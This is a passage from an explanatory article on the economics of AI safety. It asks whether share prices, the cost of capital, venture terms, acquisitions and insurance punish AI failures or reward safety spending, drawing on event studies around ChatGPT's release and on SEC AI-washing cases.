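# Do investors and markets reward or punish AI safety failures and safety investment?

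## How investors, buyers and insurers could change what AI companies spend on safety

Companies that build AI systems, or sell products that run on them, raise capital from shareholders and venture funds, are sometimes bought by larger companies, and pass part of their risk to insurers. Investors, buyers and insurers can all offer better terms to companies whose systems look safer. Economists call this kind of pressure market discipline. Bank supervisors took a strong interest in it around 2000, hoping that investors could help keep risky banks in check, but the idea has only recently been applied to AI.

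An AI failure is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. Failures range from a chatbot's false answer to a fatal crash. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a mild example, in which a travel agency's customer-service chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking.

Safety investment is spending meant to make an AI system less likely to cause harm. It includes testing and the revenue a company gives up by delaying a release. The travel agency would be making a safety investment if it paid for extra training examples on cancellation questions.

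Alignment, one kind of safety investment, is work to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A system can fail to do so because training captures only part of their intention. For example, a language model may learn to predict the next word, while its developers want accurate and helpful answers (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). One common remedy is to have people rate the model's answers and then train it further towards the answers they prefer, such as declining to act as a lawyer.

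Policies, ratings, certificates and disclosures can create an appearance of governance by signalling safety, whether or not they reduce harm. In a Frontier AI Safety Framework, for example, a developer states what safeguards it will apply once its models reach certain levels of capability. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence on how well AI risk management practices work in the real world. Someone who reads only a company's framework will struggle to tell whether the company is doing careful safety work or published the document instead of doing that work.

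### From a failure to a manager's decision

Four things have to happen before a market can change what a company spends on safety. Someone outside the company has to see the failure or precaution and expect it to change the company's cash flows or risk. A price or contract term then has to change, and the company's managers have to change what they do in response.

Investors, buyers and insurers may lack the information they need to judge an AI company's safety. In *Market discipline and financial stability*, a speech he gave as head of the Bank for International Settlements, Crockett (2001) argued that markets tend to produce too little information about risk, because whoever produces it bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit. Much of what AI developers know about safety problems during development and their models' results on internal tests stays private. Disclosure rules based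 on financial materiality cover only the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Failures are also easier to see than precautions, since a crash is more likely to make the news than an extra month of testing.

Suppose investors do see the problem. It can then lower the company's value in two ways, which Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, put into one formula:

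value = (normal cash flow − chance of a failure × expected loss) ÷ (ordinary required return + extra return for tail risk)

Tail risk is the risk of a rare but very large loss. Suppose a hypothetical company earns $100 million a year and its investors require a 10% annual return, which makes it worth $1 billion. If investors start to expect a 5% chance each year of an AI failure costing the company $100 million, its expected cash flow drops to $95 million and its value to $950 million. If the uncertainty also leads them to require a 10.5% return, the value drops to about $905 million. A failure can therefore hurt a share price even when investors don't change their forecasts of the company's ordinary sales.

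The last link, from prices to managers, has the least evidence behind it. Bliss and Flannery (2001), in *Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies*, separated monitoring, in which investors correctly assess a company's condition and trade on it, from influence, in which managers respond to the resulting prices. Earlier research had found good evidence of monitoring. To test influence, Bliss and Flannery checked whether managers' actions at 107 American bank holding companies from 1986 to 1997 followed earlier movements in the companies' stock and bond prices, and found weak and mixed evidence that they did. Investors can force a company to act in a crisis, as when lenders refused to renew Penn Central's short-term debt and it had to file for bankruptcy. But setting a safety budget is more like the routine decisions that Bliss and Flannery studied than like responding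 to such a crisis.

### Five places where terms can move

The share price is the most visible channel. A fall after an AI failure can affect managers through performance-linked pay, the threat of dismissal or a takeover. Researchers usually look at the abnormal return, the part of the price change that market-wide movements do not explain.

The cost of capital is the return investors require before they will fund a company. If a company's share price falls but its expected profits do not, new investors can buy a claim on the same profits for less money, so the company has to offer a higher return on any new capital it raises. Fewer projects are then worth funding. For example, a project that costs $100 million and pays back $108 million a year later is worth funding at a required return of 7%, but not at 9%.

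*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) estimates that when socially conscious investors sell the shares of companies they object to, those companies' cost of capital rises by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point, which would turn that 7% into 7.0044%. The effect is small because such investors hold less than 2% of American stock market wealth, and others need little inducement to buy what they sell. Expected losses differ from moral objections because whoever buys the shares of an accident-prone AI company also takes on the losses from its accidents, so an informed buyer has no reason to pay the old price.

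A young company usually has no traded shares, so investors would have to apply pressure through the venture contract. They can ask for a representation and warranty, a statement of fact that gives them a claim if it proves false. For example, the company might state that it knows of no unreported harm from its product. Investors can also make funding conditional on testing.

A buyer acquiring an entire AI company can respond to the problems it would inherit by paying less, holding back part of the payment to cover later claims, or abandoning the deal.

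A company pays an insurance premium to pass some of its losses on to an insurer. The insurer can charge more for a riskier system, require certain safeguards as a condition of cover, or use an AI exclusion to avoid covering AI losses at all.

### When a precaution pays for itself

The company's side of the decision is simple in outline. Shavell (2000), an economist of law, gives the basic case: a party that can cut its expected liability by $1,000 with a $500 precaution will probably take it. The trouble starts when the company would not have to pay for all of the harm. The fraction of a harm's total cost that falls on the company that caused it is the internalised share. A company gains from a precaution that costs c only if

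(reduction in probability) × (total harm) × (internalised share) > c

Suppose a precaution costs $5 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion harm from 3% to 1%. Society avoids $20 million of expected harm, four times the cost. The company avoids only the share of the harm it would bear itself, so it comes out ahead only if that share is more than 25%.

| Internalised share | Expected cost the company avoids | Result after paying $5 million |
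|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 million | loses $4 million |
| 25% | $5 million | breaks even |
| 50% | $10 million | gains $5 million |
| 100% | $20 million | gains $15 million |

*Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* models companies that decide how much effort to put into checking the work of AI systems. Each adds effort until the next unit costs more than the harm it saves the company itself, so companies check too little if they bear only part of the harm. The share of harm they bear falls towards zero when liability is weak, enforcement is lax, or the harm is delayed or spread over many people. According to the paper, one company's checking also produces tools and precedents that its competitors can use for free, which further weakens the incentive to check.

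A company's wealth also limits how much it can be made to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed parties that have too little reason to be careful because they cannot pay the full damages they owe. An uninsured company with $100 million in assets that causes a $1 billion harm can lose at most $100 million, however strict the court is. In the example above, the company would not spend the $5 million because doing so would reduce its expected costs by only $2 million.

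Apart from liability, a company can lose customers when its product causes harm, and some customers will pay more for a safer one. In Tsoy's theoretical model, travel agencies that use a chatbot bear the whole cost of its mistakes, and the developer of the underlying AI model bears none of it directly. The developer still has a reason to make the AI model safer, because the agencies will pay a higher fee for it. But the developer collects only part of the benefit through that fee, so it may spend less on safety than would be best for developer and agencies together. The result covers only everyday errors, because Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks.

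Competition can raise or lower spending on safety. In Tsoy's model, agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because an agency that makes fewer costly mistakes takes business from its rivals. Bengio and colleagues describe the opposite pressure on AI developers, since a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. The two accounts are compatible because Tsoy's model doesn't include delays caused by safety work. Profit lost to delay is part of the precaution's cost, c. If the $5 million precaution also holds up a product and loses $10 million of profit to a competitor, the company must bear more than 75% of the harm for the precaution to pay. For society, the lost profit is mostly a transfer from one company to another.

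All of this assumes known probabilities, but nobody can yet measure a drop from 3% to 1% with much confidence for a new AI system. Managers who are optimistic about their own product will also tend to underestimate the benefit of such a drop.

### Punishing a failure and rewarding prevention

Investors, buyers and insurers can punish a failure by giving a company worse terms after harm has happened, or reward prevention by giving it better terms for a precaution before anything has gone wrong. The threat of punishment encourages prevention only if a manager foresees the punishment, will still be in the job when it comes, and finds prevention cheaper than alternatives such as hiding incidents or buying a certificate.

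Research on workplace injuries suggests that market pressure can work against safety. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found that injury rates were about 12% higher at American companies that met or only just beat analysts' profit forecasts than at other companies. Among the companies that met or just beat forecasts, cuts to discretionary spending were associated with more injuries, which fits the idea that managers save on training and oversight to hit the target. Investors punish a missed forecast immediately (eBay's shares fell 22% after it missed one by a single cent), while the cost of an injury arrives later and is less visible. The link was weaker in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, as we would expect if companies weigh the cost of injuries against the benefit of meeting forecasts. The study shows only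 a correlation, and factory injuries are a rough guide to AI safety.

*Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) found that polluting companies polluted more when their financing costs rose, while cheaper financing hardly changed companies that were already clean. If AI companies behave the same way, higher financing costs after a safety failure could lead them to cut safety spending along with the rest of their budgets.

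Prevention is also harder to reward, because when a precaution works, nothing visible happens. An investor might know that one of two companies has a 1% yearly chance of disaster and the other a 3% chance, but not which is which. If one of them goes a year without a disaster, the investor should only raise the probability that it is the careful one from 50% to about 50.5%. When disasters are rare, a clean record is almost no evidence of care, so the investor has to look at the precautions themselves or at documents that describe them.

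Insurers are in a better position to look, and they quote a price in advance. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, cite owners of commercial property who put on new roofs and made other improvements after their premiums rose. But insurance also takes losses off the company's hands, which weakens its reason to be careful, an effect known as moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts, such as monitoring and risk-based premiums, outweigh that effect. (Trout works for a company that insures AI.)

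Suppose the company in the earlier example would bear 40% of the $1 billion harm and insures all of its share. The $5 million precaution then saves the insurer $8 million in expected claims. The company comes out $3 million ahead if the insurer takes the full $8 million off the premium, but loses $5 million if the premium stays the same.

People disagree about how much of this happens in practice. One view is that markets already penalize companies for weak AI safety through lower share prices, higher financing costs and worse contract terms. Another is that markets mostly reward the appearance of governance, whether or not it prevents harm. A third is that markets penalize companies only for harm that eventually affects the companies themselves, and ignore harm that falls only on others.

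## The view that markets already charge companies for weak AI safety

Investors who expect a company's weak AI safety to lead to lost lawsuits and customers will pay less for its shares, even if they do not care about the public. If enough investors think this way, the company faces a penalty without a regulator imposing one.

### Why investors would use the tools they have

Moreira Tomei and colleagues first point out that many large organisations hesitate to adopt AI because they cannot measure its risks. To keep up sales, some AI vendors have had to offer unlimited indemnities (promises to cover their customers' losses). These vendors already pay for the risk in their products, which gives them a reason to reduce it.

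The paper proposes four market tools. Insurers can charge riskier companies more. Outside auditors can check a company's claims about its systems, as two security firms did for Zoom after its video calls drew criticism during the pandemic. Large buyers can write safety standards into their contracts, as the American military, which has an annual budget of $916 billion, already does. Investors can examine a company's AI practices during due diligence. All four groups need comparable information, so Moreira Tomei and colleagues want AI companies to report standard measures, such as how much computing power they use for safety work each quarter.

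Investors have a reason to use that information because they dislike uncertainty. The paper expresses this in a formula:

risk-adjusted value = expected return − λ × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far the result is likely to be from the average, and λ (lambda) measures how much the investor dislikes that risk. Suppose two AI projects each have an expected return of $20 million, with a standard deviation of $10 million for the careful one and $30 million for the careless one. An investor with a λ of 0.5 values them at $15 million and $5 million. If enthusiasm about AI lowers λ to 0.1, the values become $19 million and $17 million, and the careful project's advantage shrinks from $10 million to $2 million. Moreira Tomei and colleagues say that λ is low when AI is fashionable, which would weaken the penalty for carelessness during a boom.

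Their main example of investor pressure is BP, which lost $105 billion, or 55%, of its market value after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 and paid $65 billion in clean-up costs and settlements. Investors demanded fuller disclosure of its liabilities, and BP later put $5 billion a year into moving towards renewable energy. BP's losses show how much a safety failure can cost shareholders. But the investor pressure came after the spill, and investing in renewable energy does not make the remaining oil wells safer.

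The paper adds up the assets of hedge funds ($5 trillion), private equity firms ($5 trillion), sovereign wealth funds ($11 trillion) and American pension funds ($12 trillion) to show how much money investors could use to influence AI. One percent of that $33 trillion is $330 billion, about 7,000 times the $46 million that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023.

Moreira Tomei and colleagues concede that the two sums are "not comparable". Open Philanthropy gave its money away, whereas an investor who moves 1% of a fund into careful companies still owns the shares and expects to profit from them. The companies receive new money only if they issue new shares. The total also counts some money twice, because pension funds invest partly through private equity firms and hedge funds. So the $330 billion is better understood as money whose owners could ask about safety before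 investing than as a possible budget for safety research.

### How a weak company loses value twice

Most of that argument is about what markets could do. The best evidence that they already charge companies for weak AI safety is Ceccarelli and Wang's study of how share prices moved when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

Their model describes a company by two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, z, is how heavily the company uses AI. The second, s, is the quality of its social-risk management, which covers data privacy, product safety and the treatment of staff. Using more AI raises a company's ordinary profits, but it also raises the chance p of a sudden large loss, for example from a data breach or a lawsuit over a discriminatory algorithm:

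p = p0 + ηz(1−s)²

Here p0 is the chance of such a loss for a company that uses no AI, and η (eta) sets how much AI adds to it. Ceccarelli and Wang do not estimate either number, so take 0.01 and 0.08 as an illustration. For a company that uses a lot of AI (z = 0.9) and manages its risks badly (s = 0.2), the chance is

0.01 + 0.08 × 0.9 × 0.8² = 0.056, or about 5.6%.

For an equally heavy user with good management (s = 0.8), it is

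0.01 + 0.08 × 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.013, or about 1.3%.

Because the formula squares the shortfall in management, the worst-managed companies gain most from improving. Raising the management score s from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the chance by about 2 percentage points, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 cuts it by less than 1. Management matters little to a company that barely uses AI. When AI use z is 0.1, the chance is 1.5% with bad management and 1.0% with good.

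In the model, a badly managed company also suffers a larger loss when something goes wrong. This lowers its value through both parts of Ceccarelli and Wang's valuation formula, the expected loss and the tail-risk premium, which is the extra return investors require for bearing tail risk. The premium is proportional to p times the square of the expected size of the loss, so investors mind one large loss more than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

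Suppose both companies would earn $100 million a year without failures, and investors ordinarily require a 10% return, so each would be worth $1 billion. Suppose also that a failure costs the weak company $60 million and the strong one $30 million, and that investors require an extra percentage point of return from the weak company. The formula then determines the strong company's premium.

| | Weak company (s = 0.2) | Strong company (s = 0.8) |
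|---|---|---|
| Chance of a failure in a year | 5.6% | 1.3% |
| Loss if it happens | $60 million | $30 million |
| Expected loss per year | $3.4 million | $0.4 million |
| Extra return investors require | 1.00 percentage point | 0.06 percentage points |
| Value of the company | $879 million | $990 million |

Expected losses alone reduce the weak company's value from $1 billion to $966 million. The higher required return reduces it by another $88 million, because investors will pay less for each future year's profits.

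The higher required return is also the most debatable part of the model. An investor who owns shares in 500 companies will lose little from a lawsuit against one of them. Standard finance theory says that such investors do not demand extra return for a risk they can diversify away. Ceccarelli and Wang use that theory for ordinary market risk but add a premium for disasters at single companies. The premium makes sense if many investors own only a few shares, or if AI failures tend to strike many companies together. The second condition is plausible because, as Moreira Tomei and colleagues point out, companies in different industries build on the same AI models, and one fault could spread through all of them.

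### Share prices after ChatGPT's release

In the model, investors learned from ChatGPT's release that AI was more productive than they had thought and could also do more damage. The news about productivity should help all heavy users of AI, however well they manage their risks, but the news about damage should hurt the badly managed ones most. So comparing companies with similar exposure to AI but different quality of management should reveal the price of the risk.

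Outsiders cannot observe that quality directly, so Ceccarelli and Wang used ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance practices. For about 1,800 listed American companies, they took the score that the rating firm MSCI had published by the end of October 2022. They measured each company's abnormal return from one trading day before the release to ten trading days after it. They excluded technology companies, whose shares might have risen because investors expected them to sell more AI.

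The fifth of companies with the lowest scores had an average abnormal return of −2.9%, against +1.0% for the fifth with the highest, a gap of about 4 percentage points. The gap between these simple averages shrinks to about 3 points once Ceccarelli and Wang control for industry, size, debt, profitability and other characteristics. For a $10 billion company, 3% is $300 million, which would pay for a good deal of safety work.

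Nearly all of the difference came from the lowest-rated fifth of companies, which did 2.3 points worse than the middle fifth with the same controls. Differences among better-rated companies were too small to distinguish from chance. This fits the squared term in the model. It also counts against the idea that investors were simply rewarding well-run companies, since the top fifth should then have done better than the middle fifth.

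The pattern was strongest among companies with high exposure to AI. Ceccarelli and Wang counted a company as highly exposed if it was above the median on three measures: growth in the share of its workers with AI skills, the share of its work that generative AI could do, and the amount of data it held. About 17% of companies qualified. Highly exposed companies did about 2.3 points worse than the rest among companies with low scores, and about 2.5 points better among those with better scores. A low score made little difference to companies with less exposure.

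This is the strongest support for the view that markets already penalize companies for weak AI safety. The tool was only days old, so few of these companies could have had an AI failure involving it. If investors lowered their valuations because they expected these companies to handle the tool badly, the penalty came before the harm, while managers could still act to prevent it.

The social part of the score, not the environmental or governance parts, accounted for the link with AI exposure. Within the social part, data privacy and security stood out. A company whose privacy score was one standard deviation lower had a return about 2.2 points lower, although MSCI gave that score to fewer than half of the companies with full data. Ceccarelli and Wang tested only criteria with scores for at least a third of the sample, which excluded product safety, a criterion closer to what most people mean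 by AI safety.

Share option prices provide similar evidence. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so a put with a fixed price far below today's share price insures against a crash. Between November and December 2022, this insurance became more expensive, relative to protection against smaller falls, for companies with low ESG scores than for others. The evidence is only moderately strong, because the result for the overall ESG score just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The effect was also no larger for companies with high AI exposure. Ceccarelli and Wang reply that the sample with option data was smaller and the measures noisier. They add that investors may reassess the risk at every badly managed company, while the effect on a company's value depends on how much AI it uses.

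Analysts' profit forecasts did not move with the scores at any horizon. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that the markdown came from a higher required return rather than lower expected profits, so the data support only one half of the model's double penalty. But analysts usually forecast a normal year and may leave out a disaster with a 5% chance. Crash insurance also becomes more expensive both when investors think a crash is more likely and when they are more averse to one. So neither test rules out that investors expected larger losses.

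### Safety or paperwork

An ESG score is a doubtful measure of how safely a company uses AI. MSCI (2024) lists the inputs to its privacy and data security score, and none concerns AI. They include security certificates, the share of staff who receive training, how often the company audits its systems, and whether it has a plan for data breaches. Most of the information comes from the company's own disclosures, although MSCI subtracts up to five points for scandals.

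The score also mixes how careful a company is with what business it is in. MSCI's formula is

score = 7 − (exposure − management)

where exposure reflects how much sensitive data the business handles and where it operates (MSCI counts it as at least 2). A data-heavy bank with an exposure of 8 and a management score of 6 gets a 5. So does a manufacturer with an exposure of 3 that does almost nothing about privacy and scores 1 for management.

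Ceccarelli and Wang tested the two components, exposure and management, separately, comparing companies within the same industry. Each extra point of exposure was associated with a return 1.2 percentage points lower, and each extra point of management with a return 0.4 percentage points higher. Investors therefore seem to have responded to both, but part of the apparent penalty for carelessness was a penalty for handling personal data.

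Ceccarelli and Wang argue that ratings are still better than the alternatives. Counting what companies write about AI in their reports, for example, would measure how much a company talks about AI, not how well it manages it. They also found that companies with higher overall ESG scores in October 2022 were less likely to suffer a cyberattack or data breach in 2023 and 2024. One extra point on the ten-point scale was associated with a chance about 1 percentage point lower. So the scores reflect more than the appearance of governance, at least for data breaches, but it is still unknown whether they predict failures of AI systems.

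The choice of rating firm matters somewhat. S&P Global's scores give a similar result. Sustainalytics's scores point in the same direction, but the link can be distinguished from chance only after Ceccarelli and Wang use another firm's ratings to filter out some of the noise.

High scores might also go along with something else that investors value. For example, companies with high ESG ratings were said to have held up better in the stock market crash at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. In *ESG did not immunize stocks during the COVID-19 crisis*, Demers, Hendrikse and colleagues (2021) found that this advantage disappeared once they accounted for industry, risk, finances and investment in intangible assets such as research, but that intangible assets did predict returns.

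Ceccarelli and Wang answer this objection better than the Covid studies did. They control directly for AI skills and data, which are themselves intangible assets, and find no reliable relation between ESG scores and exposure to AI. If the advantage came from being well run in general, it should also have appeared among companies with little AI exposure, and it did not. But they do not control for research spending or brands in general, so some doubt remains.

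### One date, several pieces of news

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but bigger financial news came that afternoon, when the head of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, signalled that it would soon slow its interest rate rises. The Los Angeles Times (2022) reported in *Stocks rally after Fed chair signals slowdown in rate hikes* that the S&P 500 rose 3.1% and the Nasdaq 4.4%. The Fed's next meeting, on 13–14 December (Fortune, 2022), fell on the last two days of the period Ceccarelli and Wang studied.

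Abnormal returns still reflect some effects of interest rates, which matter more to companies with heavy debts or distant profits. If low-scoring companies with high AI exposure differed from others in their debts or the timing of their profits, news about the Fed could cause part of the gap.

The timing adds to the doubt. One day after ChatGPT's release, the link between scores and returns was weak enough to be due to chance. It became statistically significant after about five trading days and was strongest after ten. Investors may have gradually realised how important ChatGPT was as its users grew to 100 million within two months, which would explain the slow growth. But with every extra day, more unrelated news could also have affected returns.

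Ceccarelli and Wang respond that the gap did not reverse over the following month and that it remained after they adjusted for other common patterns in share returns. It also remained when they used a statistical method that allows for similar companies' shares moving together, which can make ordinary tests overstate their certainty. Their best reply is that the gap was concentrated in companies with high AI exposure. Anyone who attributes the gap to interest rates would have to explain why rates hurt low-scoring companies only when they were also exposed to AI.

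They also looked at 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board unexpectedly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days. Press reports linked the dismissal to disagreements about safety, so Ceccarelli and Wang treat it as news about the risks of AI but not about its productivity. From one trading day before the dismissal to two days after, companies with ESG scores one standard deviation higher had returns about 0.5 percentage points higher. The link was again stronger among companies with high AI exposure.

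A second event makes coincidence less likely, but its meaning is unclear. In findings that OpenAI later published, the law firm WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety or security. Investors in November 2023 could not have read those findings and may well have believed the reports about safety. They may also have worried that the supplier of a tool many companies used was about to collapse, which is a concern about productivity rather than safety.

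A more precisely dated test came on 31 March 2023, when the Italian data protection authority ruled that ChatGPT broke data protection law and banned it. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares in Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in those with less. This shows that share prices can react to a legal problem with an AI system. However, the violation was OpenAI's, and the companies that lost value were potential users of ChatGPT that had lost access to it.

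### Companies that use AI and companies that build it

Ceccarelli and Wang left out two broad industry groups: information, and professional, scientific and technical services. They did so because technology companies tend to have high ESG scores and also had the most to gain from the excitement over ChatGPT. Including them could have produced the same pattern even if investors had no concern about risk.

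Because of this choice, the study covers companies that use AI and largely leaves out those that develop it. A bank with a good privacy score has probably trained its staff and protected its customer records, but it has not done alignment research. The study therefore cannot show whether investors would pay more for a developer that had done such research.

Investor pressure on companies that use AI could still reach developers indirectly. If investors mark down a careless bank's shares, the bank has a reason to pay more for a safer AI system, much as the travel agencies do in Tsoy's model. This is plausible, but Ceccarelli and Wang do not test whether low-scoring companies changed suppliers or spent more on safety after their shares fell.

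### A penalty for companies or a reward for shareholders

If investors require a higher return from companies with weak AI safety, those companies' shares should first fall and then earn more than others. The companies' higher cost of capital is the extra return new shareholders get for carrying the risk. High later returns on these shares could therefore be a sign that markets penalize weak safety.

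Ceccarelli and Wang looked for this in stock returns from 2023 and 2024. They built a portfolio from companies with high AI exposure, buying the fifth with the lowest ESG scores and betting against the fifth with the highest. It gained about 55% over the two years. The same strategy among companies with less AI exposure gained about 16%, mostly after the US presidential election in November 2024. After adjusting for common risk factors, the first portfolio earned an extra 0.08% to 0.09% a day, and the second earned almost nothing extra.

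That daily figure comes to roughly 20% a year, far too much to be a tail-risk premium of the size the first test implies. Suppose investors require a 10% return from a company whose profits stay constant. If its shares fall 5% because investors want more compensation for risk, their required return has risen to only about 10.5%. Shareholders should then earn an extra half a percentage point a year, one-fortieth of what this portfolio earned. Even if investors expected the risk to last only two years, a 5% fall would give them about an extra 2.5% a year.

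Something else must have produced most of the gain, possibly good luck. In *Dissecting Green Returns*, Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2021) explain how easily past returns can mislead. From late 2012 to 2020, the shares of environmentally friendly American companies outperformed those of unfriendly ones by a cumulative 174 percentage points. Pástor and colleagues found that concern about the climate had grown unexpectedly and pushed up the prices of friendly companies, even though investors could expect lower future returns from them than from the others.

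German government bonds show this more clearly, since investors can see a bond's expected return in its yield. From 2020, Germany issued green bonds with the same maturity and payments as existing ordinary bonds. The ten-year green bond had a lower yield than its ordinary twin from the start, and the difference grew almost fourfold in little more than a year. As the difference grew, the green bond's price rose relative to its twin's, so its owners earned more than the twin's owners despite the green bond's lower expected return.

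The same thing could have happened in reverse to companies with weak AI safety. Suppose investors marked down their shares in December 2022 because they feared many lawsuits and breaches, but fewer occurred than expected. The shares would then have earned high returns as the penalty disappeared. High returns in 2023 and 2024 could therefore come from either a persistent penalty or a fading one, but only a persistent penalty would give managers a lasting reason to invest in safety.

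Ceccarelli and Wang are cautious about the size of the gain because the portfolio draws on only 211 companies with high AI exposure, with about 42 on each side, and the calculation ignores trading costs. They do not claim to have found a new risk factor, because their statistical evidence falls short of the stricter standard that finance researchers recommend for such claims. They put more weight on the contrast between companies with high and low exposure. They argue that gains from AI's productivity should cancel out, since both sides of the portfolio contain heavily exposed companies. This argument holds only if the low-scoring companies gained no more from AI than the high-scoring ones did over those two years.

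A better test would directly estimate the returns investors require. Pástor and colleagues did this for green shares by finding the rate of return that makes a company's forecast profits worth its current share price. Repeating the calculation for AI-exposed companies for each year since 2022 would show whether those with weak safety still pay more for capital. It would not show whether paying more makes them safer. In Hartzmark and Shue's study, polluters responded to higher financing costs by polluting more.

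## The view that markets reward the appearance of governance

Ceccarelli and Wang had to judge companies' safety from an MSCI score based largely on the companies' own disclosures. Investors are in much the same position, because they cannot inspect an AI model to see whether it is safe, and its developer may not be sure either. People who think markets reward appearances argue that investors therefore favor companies for what they can see, such as a certificate, a published safety policy or a board committee on AI. In their view, companies then supply whichever of these costs least and still impresses investors.

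If a $1 million policy document raises a company's value as much as $20 million of testing does, even an honest manager who answers to shareholders will struggle to justify the testing.

### When a signal tells investors something

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an employer can learn from a job applicant's degree even if the applicant learned nothing useful while earning it. The degree is informative as long as weaker applicants find it too costly to get. By the same reasoning, a safety certificate separates safe companies from careless ones only if

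cost to a safe company < gain in value < cost to a careless company

Suppose investors would pay $50 million more for a company they knew to be safe than for one they knew to be careless. A certificate costs a safe company $10 million and a careless one $60 million, because the careless company must first repair its systems. Only the safe company buys it, so investors can trust the certificate.

If the careless company can get the same certificate for $12 million of documents, it will buy one too, and investors can no longer use the certificate to tell the two apart. Once they realise this, they will no longer pay the full $50 million. If half of the certified companies are safe, investors will value a certified company at $25 million more than one they know to be careless. Both companies still buy the certificate, because investors would assume that a company without one was careless.

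| | Hard to fake | Easy to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Careless company's cost | $60 million | $12 million |
| Who buys the certificate | Safe company only | Both |
| Extra value of a certified company | $50 million | $25 million |
| Safe company's net gain | $40 million | $15 million |
| Careless company's net gain | nothing | $13 million |
| Advantage of being safe | $40 million | $2 million |

When the certificate is easy to fake, a careless company that became safe would gain only the $2 million it saved on documents. Investors would still pay $25 million more for a certified company than for an uncertified one. A researcher could therefore find that certified companies are worth more even though the market gives them almost no reason to be safe.

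How hard a signal is to fake depends mostly on who checks it. An outside auditor who tests a company's systems can refuse to approve a careless company. But writing its own safety framework is about as easy for a careless developer as for a careful one. The same is true of signing voluntary commitments on responsible AI, as some venture funds have done.

Warnings about AI in annual reports are now so common that they reveal little about any one company. The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026) cites an analysis that found nearly three quarters of S&P 500 companies listed AI as a material risk by August 2025. Only a handful specifically addressed the damage that errors in AI-generated content could do, and 11 warned that AI might hurt their reputation without explaining how. Companies have a legal motive to include such warnings, since American law protects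 their forecasts from some fraud suits if the forecasts come with meaningful warnings.

### False claims about AI

If investors reward appearances, some companies will make false claims. The best-documented ones are about what a company's AI can do, or whether it has any, a practice lawyers call AI washing.

In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. The SEC found that both had told clients they used AI in ways they did not (White & Case, *New Settlements Demonstrate the SEC's Ongoing Efforts to Hold Companies Accountable*). Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000 (Fund Directions, *Avoiding SEC 'AI washing' penalties*).

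In January 2025 the SEC acted against Presto Automation, which sold restaurants an AI system for taking orders. Presto had not disclosed that another company owned the technology, or that people had to step in far more often than Presto had suggested. The settlement included no fine. The State of AI wiki describes the case as the first AI-washing action against a publicly traded company.

Two cases from 2026 look more like ordinary fraud with AI in the sales pitch. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a Texas man who allegedly raised $12.3 million from about 150 investors, partly by promising to trade crypto assets with AI bots. Romero's *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (2026) reports that the SEC accused two shell entities of taking $12.5 million from more than 300 investors through a fake AI trading platform.

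The SEC did not accuse anyone in these five cases of overstating how safe an AI system was. The Presto case comes closest, because the company's system often needed human help and so was less reliable than investors had reason to think. Still, the cases support part of the argument about appearances, because these companies and individuals expected investors or clients to pay for claims that were hard to check.

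SEC officials have kept AI washing a priority, and in May 2025 they called it an immediate one (DLA Piper, 2025). In October 2026 David Woodcock, the SEC's head of enforcement, told Reuters that the agency was examining what AI companies disclose to investors. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) notes that Reuters named no company under examination. Woodcock said the main concern was accurate disclosure of "material information", so a false claim about safety would interest the SEC only if it mattered to investors.

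Meanwhile, the SEC is bringing fewer cases of all kinds. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports 583 enforcement actions in fiscal 2024, 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026. The agency's leaders say they do not measure success by the number of cases and want to concentrate on fraud and harm to investors. WilmerHale expects the SEC's own use of AI to help it spot suspicious filings earlier.

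The SEC's focus on fraud matters for safety claims because a developer that exaggerated how thoroughly it tested a model would often look more like a company with a poor cybersecurity disclosure than like a man running a fake trading scheme. The SEC brought cases about weak cybersecurity disclosures and controls in 2024, but Gibson Dunn found none in the agency's 2025 results.

The United States has no disclosure rule specific to AI. In December 2025 an advisory committee recommended that the SEC require companies to define what they mean by AI and disclose how their boards oversee it. A careless company could meet the second requirement by setting up a committee.

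Penalties can make false signals more expensive. In the certificate example, a careless company spends $12 million on documents to pass for a safe one and gain $50 million, so only an expected penalty above $38 million would deter it. If it had a 10% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $380 million. At those odds, a penalty the size of Delphia's would add $22,500 to the expected cost. The $40 million that a large agricultural company paid the SEC in 2026, over allegations that it had inflated the results of an important division, would add $4 million. The comparison is rough, because Delphia was a small firm with less to gain, and a company that gets caught can also lose customers and face lawsuits from its shareholders.

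### What shareholders sue over

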